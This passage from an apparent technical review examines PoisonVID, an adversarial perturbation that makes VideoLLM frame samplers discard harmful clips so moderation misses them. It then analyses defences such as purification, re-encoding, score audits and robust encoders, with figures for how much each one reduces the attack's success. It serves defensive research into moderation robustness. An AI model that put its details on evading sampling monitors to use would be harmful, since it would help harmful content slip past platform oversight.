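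The motion penalty could even make matters worse, because keeping the sequence consistent may pull a harmful frame towards the harmless ones on either side. This would fit the 21.1% fall in how much the best-matching frame stood out. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare sparse frames with closely spaced ones, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Cleaning the full video before selecting frames would preserve the motion that VideoPure relies on.

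*FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer video purifier that replaces random pixels with noise and reconstructs the missing content. Its training gives less weight to fine detail, on the assumption that perturbations are concentrated there and meaningful content is mostly in broader shapes. With FMVP, action classifiers were more than 87% accurate against a standard gradient attack. The assumption may suit moderation less well, because a small weapon is also fine detail.

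FMVP can also detect perturbed videos. Its AUC, a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for the standard attack and 0.79 for a fainter one. A platform could use such a detector to send suspicious uploads to a human reviewer, even if cleaning couldn't restore the evidence. However, these tests used action classifiers, not VideoLLMs or frame samplers.

### Removing token compression

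Even if cleaning preserves the evidence, the VideoLLM may lose it when compressing the visual tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested this by repeating the corner-window and overlay experiments without compression, using DiffPure and PAD as the defences.

The change differed between models. The LLaVA models stopped pooling each 2 × 2 block of patches, and VideoLLaMA3 stopped dropping and merging tokens. ShareGPT4Video puts all 32 frames into one montage, so the researchers had it encode the montage in a finer grid.

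Zhu and colleagues describe the rise in average HDR from 4.8% to 11.0% as restoring detection, but the models still missed 89% of the videos. Every test included one of the two defences, so the results don't show whether cleaning helped or whether the extra tokens alone would have produced the same improvement. The tests included no harmless videos, so some models may have just become more likely to answer "yes" when they received an unfamiliar number of tokens.

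The researchers explain the small gains of LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 and ShareGPT4Video by saying that these models never encode a usable sign of the harm. This explanation fits LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO less well, because that model had the lowest HDR in the main study but gained more than either of the other two on crime and pornography.

Research on still images also links compression to weaker robustness. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) compared image-language models that kept between 10% and 100% of their visual tokens. The gap between performance on clean and perturbed images grew as the models kept fewer tokens. The paper attributes this mainly to how the models rank tokens by importance.

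An attacker can target that ranking directly. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes CAA, an attack that manipulates which tokens a model keeps, including a version that uses surrogate models. PoisonVID does something similar with frames. Restoring a frame to the selection might therefore not be enough if a second ranking can still discard the relevant part of it.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, report that dropping tokens can also make models safer. Their method removes visual tokens that are far from the language model's own features, and reduces both hallucinations and successful jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training). The two findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. A jailbreak attacker needs the image to influence the model, so discarding unusual tokens can weaken the attack.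 An uploader trying to evade moderation wants the model to miss the harmful content, so discarding the tokens that show it helps the uploader.

### Why models recover sexual content more often

The ten highest HDRs in the study were all for pornography. On average, the image defences recovered pornography about 2.5 times as often as crime and violence. With VideoPure, the rates were 7.3% for pornography, 1.6% for crime and 1.4% for violence.

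Zhu and colleagues argue that a model can often recognise pornography from one still image, while recognising crime and violence depends more on what happens over time. A single frame may not show whether two people are fighting or playing. If only one harmful frame reaches the model, cleaning can make that frame clearer but can't supply the moments before and after it.

The compression test offers some support, since it restored spatial detail without adding frames. The average gain was about 11 points for pornography, 6 for crime and 2 for violence, but VideoLLaMA3's 28-point gain on pornography accounts for much of the difference. The 32B LLaVA model gained more on crime than on pornography, so spatial detail can matter a lot for crime too.

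Counting refusals as detections could also contribute to pornography's higher detection rate, because models may be more likely to refuse when a question or video involves sex. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many detections were refusals. Counting refusals separately would show how much of the difference comes from better recognition.

### PoisonVID's own tests before selection

Cao and colleagues tested several defences on one VideoLLM with the DKS sampler. They applied the defences before frame selection, when a defence could still restore a harmful frame's rank. PAD, AdvIT and ComDefend lowered PoisonVID's success rate by only 2.0 to 5.9 points.

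PAD removes patches, so it is a poor match for PoisonVID. AdvIT is also a poor match because it looks for frames that are inconsistent with their neighbours, and PoisonVID adds the same perturbation to every frame of the clip. The clearest inconsistency is at the edges of the clip, where there is already a cut. ComDefend is the best match because it tries to remove a small perturbation from an otherwise visible picture.

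Cao and colleagues also tried CD and De-Pois, two data-poisoning defences that look for training examples an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Neither was an obvious choice against PoisonVID, but CD lowered its success rate by 7.7 points and De-Pois by 8.7, more than the three tools for adversarial inputs did. They may have detected how unusual the harmful clip looked beside the carrier, rather than the perturbation.

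According to the paper's discussion of ethics, only two defences, both aimed at frame selection, recovered more than a few points, and the weaker one recovered 8.0. The better of the two data-poisoning defences recovered slightly more than that, so this statement understates its effect.

Removing the perturbation completely would still leave many videos undetected. Plain frame replacement succeeds against DKS about 42% of the time on average, compared with 90% for PoisonVID, so complete removal would lower the success rate by about 48 points. Even the 8.7-point reduction is less than a fifth of that. In another of the paper's tests, downscaling uploads had a much larger effect than any of these five defences.

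Cao and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the defences, which might weaken an adapted attack even less. Jiang and colleagues found that adapting an attack helped greatly against temporal shuffling, a defence that randomly reorders a video's frames. In one set of tests, a classifier with this defence was 84% accurate against a standard attack, but only 13% accurate against an attack that took the shuffling into account.

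DKS is also a poor sampler for testing whether cleaning can get evicted frames selected again, because PoisonVID's default perturbation evicted no frames under DKS in the selection tests. A much better test would be to run ComDefend or DiffPure before AKS, where the perturbation does evict harmful frames, and count how many harmful frames AKS then selects.

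## Defences at frame selection and independent checks

If PoisonVID has pushed a harmful frame out of the selection, cleaning the remaining frames can't bring it back. A platform has to select frames differently or check some of the frames that the sampler discarded. Each measure in the table lets the platform stop relying on one part of the process that an uploader can influence.

| Measure | What the platform no longer has to trust | Tested against PoisonVID |
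|---|---|---|
| Combining relevance scorers | Any single scorer | Yes, with DKS |
| Re-encoding uploads | The exact pixels in the uploaded file | Yes, with AKS |
| Random budgets and guaranteed coverage | A fixed cutoff, or the ranking itself | No |
| Score logs and audits | The sampler's choice of what to discard | No |
| A separate harm detector | The VideoLLM's answer | Yes, on frames the sampler had selected |
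| Robust encoders, counterattacks and smoothing | The scorer's response to small pixel changes | No |

### Combining relevance scorers

A perturbation made using one scoring model may barely change another model's scores. In one test by Cao and colleagues, PoisonVID cut the harmful frames' BLIP score from 0.994 to 0.0002, but their CLIP score only from 0.287 to 0.285. A sampler that used both scores might still find the harmful clip.

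The researchers tested a defence called ERS, which combines the relevance scores of several small vision-language models. On LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 with the DKS sampler, ERS lowered PoisonVID's average attack success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%, with drops ranging from 13 points for scams to 21 for pornography. Replacing frames without the perturbation succeeds about 55% of the time in the same setup, so ERS removed about two-fifths of the increase in success rate due to the perturbation.

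It is less clear why ERS helped. Cao and colleagues explain that a perturbation tuned to one scorer does not affect another, but they made the perturbation on BLIP and DKS scores frames with CLIP, so the original scorer should have been almost unaffected too. ERS may have selected better frames, in which case it would also help against unperturbed clips. Testing ERS against plain frame replacement would check this. As with the cleaning tools, AKS would be a better sampler for the experiment.

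If a platform simply averages the scores, BLIP will largely determine the ranking, because its scores vary over a much wider range than CLIP's. The perturbed frames above would average 0.14, so a harmless frame that scored 0.20 with BLIP and 0.18 with CLIP would outrank them with an average of 0.19, despite its much lower CLIP score. Letting each scorer select its own share of the frames would avoid this problem. The paper doesn't explain how ERS weights its scorers.

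### Re-encoding uploads

Video platforms usually recompress each upload and store copies at several resolutions, so a moderator doesn't work from the exact file the attacker prepared. Cao and colleagues re-encoded PoisonVID videos in four ways, then ran AKS and a VideoLLM on the results. H.264 and H.265 are common compression formats, and a higher CRF setting discards more detail.

| Re-encoding | ASR | Harmful frames kept (of 4) | Relevance of harmful frames |
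|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.72 | 0.0002 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 83% | 1.22 | 0.018 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 82% | 1.28 | 0.049 |
| H.264, CRF 32 | 77% | 1.52 | 0.061 |
| Downscaling to 360p | 46% | 1.85 | 0.482 |

Re-encoding can weaken the attack without erasing the perturbation. It only has to raise the harmful frames' relevance scores above those of enough harmless frames, and a small increase can be enough because many harmless frames also score close to zero. H.264 at CRF 28 restored less than 2% of the harmful frames' original relevance, but AKS kept half a harmful frame more per video. That was about half of the harmful frames lost to the attack, since AKS kept 1.69 on average in the tests without a perturbation.

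Downscaling helps most because the perturbation is a fine pattern of pixel changes. Shrinking a frame averages neighbouring pixels, so many of the changes cancel out, while larger shapes such as two people fighting remain.

When the video was re-encoded at 360p, AKS kept 1.85 harmful frames, slightly more than the 1.69 it kept without a perturbation. This count doesn't support Cao and colleagues' claim that even this re-encoding leaves most of the ranking poisoned.

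The perturbation may also explain little of the remaining 46% success rate. In the main experiments, where AKS usually kept more than three harmful frames, frame replacement alone succeeded 21% to 39% of the time, depending on the model. With only 1.85 harmful frames, a model would probably miss more clips even without the perturbation, and the lower resolution may also hide some events. The experiment lacks a control set of unperturbed videos re-encoded in the same way.

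The frame count doesn't fully explain the fall in ASR, though. Re-encoding at CRF 32 restored 0.8 harmful frames and lowered the ASR by 17 points, while switching from CRF 32 to 360p restored only another 0.33 frames but lowered the ASR by a further 31 points. Downscaling may therefore also have made the selected frames easier for the VideoLLM to interpret, which would fit the evidence that PoisonVID causes some signal loss as well as eviction.

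A platform that already stores a 360p copy could run its sampler on that copy with little extra computation. It could then send the VideoLLM the matching full-resolution frames to preserve small details such as a weapon. But those frames would still contain the perturbation, so the defence would help less if signal loss is a large part of the problem.

### Random budgets and guaranteed coverage

Cao and colleagues suggest varying the number of frames the sampler keeps, so that an attacker can't know how low a score must fall. This offers little protection against PoisonVID, which doesn't use the budget and already lowers the scores as far as it can. Based on their budget test on AKS, choosing at random between 32, 64 and 128 frames would keep 1.71 perturbed harmful frames on average. A fixed budget of 75 frames, roughly the average of the three, would keep about 1.6 if the count rises steadily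 between 64 and 128. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from keeping more frames rather than from varying the number.

Zhu and colleagues call for coverage guarantees, which would ensure that frame selection includes every safety-relevant part of the video, regardless of its relevance scores. The simplest version reserves some frames at fixed intervals. These frames must be no more than four seconds apart to include at least one from any four-second clip. A two-minute video therefore needs 31 reserved frames, nearly all of a 32-frame budget. A five-minute video needs 76, and a ten-minute video needs 151.

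Coverage also doesn't guarantee detection, since VideoLLMs usually fail to report a harmful clip when only one of the 32 frames they receive is harmful. The reserved frames would probably be more useful to a detector that judges each one separately.

Newer frame selectors depend less on a strict relevance ranking, although their developers designed them for accuracy, not security. *AdaRD-key* includes a gate that selects frames by visual diversity alone when the video matches the question poorly. This could help against PoisonVID, since a spliced clip usually looks different from its carrier even when its relevance score is close to zero. *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes AdaQ, an alternative to keeping only the top-scoring frames. The paper finds that the usual hard cutoff works well for locating a single detail, but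 that even without an attacker it works worse for questions about a whole video and its results depend heavily on the scoring model.

### Score logs and audits of discarded frames

A platform can log relevance scores and check them later for signs of tampering. Cao and colleagues suggest that the log would reveal an abrupt collapse in the scores. But the platform would have only the perturbed upload, not the original clip with its high scores, so a harmful clip that scores 0.0002 would look the same in the log as any scene unrelated to violence.

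A log would be more informative if it compared two scores for the same frame. After the perturbation, the harmful frames had BLIP scores near zero, but their CLIP scores were normal for footage that matches the description. Their mean relevance score also rose from 0.0002 to 0.482 when the researchers downscaled the video, whereas an ordinary frame's score should change much less. A system could send videos that show either difference to a human reviewer. Nobody has measured how often harmless videos would show the same differences, and the downscaling check would work only if downscaling damages the perturbation.

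An audit checks some of the discarded frames directly. If the sampler discards $D$ frames, $h$ of them harmful, and the platform checks $k$ at random, the chance that it checks at least one harmful frame is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{D-h}{k}}{\binom{D}{k}}.$$

Suppose the sampler keeps 32 of 100 candidate frames and discards 68, including three of the clip's four harmful frames. A random audit of 10 discarded frames includes at least one of those three 38% of the time, and an audit of 20 does so 65% of the time. Reaching 90% requires auditing 36 frames.

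These figures assume that the checker recognises every harmful frame. If it recognises each one 70% of the time, independently of the others, the 10-frame audit finds the clip only 28% of the time. But the chance of detection rises with repeated uploads. If someone posts five such videos, 10-frame audits with a perfect checker have a 91% chance of catching at least one.

Checking evenly spaced frames works better than checking frames at random. The three discarded harmful frames come from the same clip, so they are adjacent when the discarded frames are sorted by time. Checking every third discarded frame takes at most 23 checks and always includes one of the three, whereas 23 random checks would include one only 72% of the time.

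### A separate harm detector

Besides ERS, Cao and colleagues tested VLM-Det, which adds a harm detector to check the frames the sampler selects. It lowered PoisonVID's average success rate from 93.2% to 85.2% on the same model and sampler. The reduction ranged from 4 percentage points for crime to 14 for violence.

If those extra detections were correct, the VideoLLM had received some harmful frames but did not report them, which would again suggest signal loss under DKS. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the detector, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to answer "harmful".

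VLM-Det makes the platform less dependent on the VideoLLM's answer, but it still relies on the sampler to select its frames. A more independent detector would choose its own frames. At one frame per second, it would examine four frames from a 4-second clip, regardless of how the sampler ranked them. A single random frame, as in the image-based filter that Kang and colleagues tested, would usually miss a clip that short.

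Judging frames one at a time also prevents many harmless frames from outweighing a few harmful ones, but it increases false alarms. A two-minute video at one frame per second has 120 frames. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 70% of harmless videos of this length. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would still flag 11%. Flagging a video only when two neighbouring frames are flagged would reduce the 70% to about 1% if mistakes were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same mistakes.

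Another option is a classifier trained specifically for video safety. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that samples at most one frame per second. A small probe first classifies the video from a model's internal features. If the probe's confidence is below 0.9, a slower model reasons about the video using the probe's scores and a caption for each frame. The sampling doesn't depend on relevance scores, so PoisonVID could not remove frames from the sample.

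Nahin and colleagues compared SafeLens with other models on AI-generated videos in six harmful categories and one safe category:

| Model | Average accuracy | Violence | Safe videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.9% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 71.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 58.9% | 73.1% | 88.5% |

SafeLens had the best average but did worse than the others on violence and on safe videos. The violence figures may understate how often each model would raise an alert, because placing a violent video in another harmful category counts as a mistake. The result for safe videos is a bigger practical problem, because SafeLens would flag about 205 of every 1,000 harmless videos if the same error rate held for ordinary uploads.

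The main SafeLens results don't include perturbed videos or short harmful clips inserted into longer ones. The classifier could still miss a short clip among many harmless frames, and an uploader's perturbation might affect its visual features. A safety classifier can also depend on relevance judgments. For example, according to Nahin and colleagues, SafeWatch discards some visual tokens, which concentrates its computation on frames relevant to its policies.

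Some harmful videos would pass any check of individual frames, even without an attack. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied videos whose separate scenes, or whose picture and sound, are harmless on their own but harmful together. When the harm was spread across scenes, viewers judged 96% of the complete videos harmful but only 2.5% of the isolated parts. With guidance on the categories of harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these videos, detecting 44%. With a basic prompt it detected 18%, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Additional training improved the strongest results by more than 60 points. PoisonVID's clips are different because a person can recognise the harm from the clip alone.

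### Making the scorer harder to fool

A platform could also make the relevance scorer less sensitive to small pixel changes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed FARE, which retrains CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images. Let $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ be the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

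For each training image $x_i$, the procedure looks for the perturbed version $z$ whose new embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image. It then adjusts the encoder to bring these two embeddings closer.

The method suits frame selection because it doesn't use text. If a perturbed frame's embedding stays close to the original, its cosine similarity to any question must also change little. The protection would therefore not depend on how a moderator phrases the question.

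Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. They averaged the model's scores on two captioning tests and two sets of questions about images. The captioning scores can exceed 100, so these averages aren't percentages.

| Image encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
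| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The improvement under attack is large, but a platform would lose some accuracy on ordinary uploads. PoisonVID also allows changes of 8/255, twice the larger limit used in training. But these were white-box attacks, and a perturbation prepared on another model should usually be weaker.

The tests used still images, so they don't show whether FARE would keep harmful frames in a video sampler's selection. A robust CLIP also wouldn't protect the default version of AKS, which scores frames with BLIP. Zhu and colleagues left FARE out of their comparison of defences because it changes the model's weights.

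Test-time counterattacks change the image and leave the model's weights unchanged. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced the method in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They found that a little random noise moves an attacked image's CLIP embedding less than it moves a clean image's. If noise moves an image's embedding too little, their defence makes a small change to the image, by default in two optimisation steps, that pushes the embedding away from its current position.

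Xing and colleagues tested the method on 16 image classification datasets, not on video. The published version protects CLIP, but PoisonVID's default perturbation hardly changes the CLIP score, so the method would have little to reverse. A platform using AKS would have to adapt the method to BLIP, and Cao and colleagues did not test such a version.

Randomised smoothing scores many noisy copies of a frame and averages the results. For a score between 0 and 1, this gives a mathematical guarantee. If $\bar r(x)$ is the average score under random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

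$$\bar r(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar r(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The guarantee is too weak for PoisonVID's perturbation limit. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and very strong noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a frame with an average score of 0.99 is certain to stay above 0.5 only if the length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, is at most 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives a length of 12.2. Smoothing might still help in practice, but it can't certify that the frame would keep a high score. Cao and colleagues mention smoothing as a possible defence but don't test it.

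### Computing cost

Cao and colleagues point out that all the useful mitigations use some of the computation that prompt-guided sampling is meant to save. The amounts differ greatly, and the table gives rough figures for a two-minute video with 120 candidate frames.

| Measure | Extra work per video |
|---|---|
| Scoring an existing 360p copy | Almost none |
| Robust encoder | None after training |
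| Audit of 20 discarded frames | 20 detector checks |
| Second relevance scorer | 120 scorings |
| Separate detector at 1 frame per second | 120 detector checks |
| Counterattack with two steps | At least 240 forward and backward passes |
| Smoothing with 100 noisy copies | 12,000 scorings |

A check by a large multimodal model takes far more computation than a CLIP score, and FRAG already uses such a model to score 256 frames. Training a robust encoder takes relatively little computation, since FARE needed about 0.2% of the amount used to train CLIP.

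Running a slower model only when necessary can also reduce processing time. On a single high-end GPU, SafeLens took 1.76 seconds per video on average, compared with 5.02 seconds for its slower stage. The platform would still have to run its checks on every upload, while the PoisonVID attacker needs less than two minutes on one GPU to prepare a clip.

### When the uploader knows about the defence

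Cao and colleagues prepared their perturbations without accounting for ERS, the added detector or re-encoding, so their results apply to an uploader who doesn't know about these measures or ignores them. An informed uploader could do at least as well by using the same perturbations, so the success rates of 77.5% against ERS and 85.2% against the detector are minimums for the best attack. The 46% success rate after downscaling is also a minimum, and any uploader can find out that platforms re-encode videos.

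The researchers argue that no defence limited to relevance scoring can stop an attacker who adapts to it. That is plausible, but they didn't build or test such an attack. Xing and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier test-time defences.

Random audits depend less on secrecy, because an uploader who knows that a platform checks 20 discarded frames still can't predict which 20 it will check. The audit still needs a detector that recognises the harmful frames despite the perturbation, so the detector should not use the same scoring model as the sampler.

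A fixed defence can do well against one attack and badly against another. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for video classifiers, using attacks adapted to each defence where possible. Cropping and resizing the video raised accuracy from 9% to 56% under one attack, but only from 5% to 9% under a standard gradient attack. The benchmark's software also includes randomised smoothing, but the published comparison gives no score for it.
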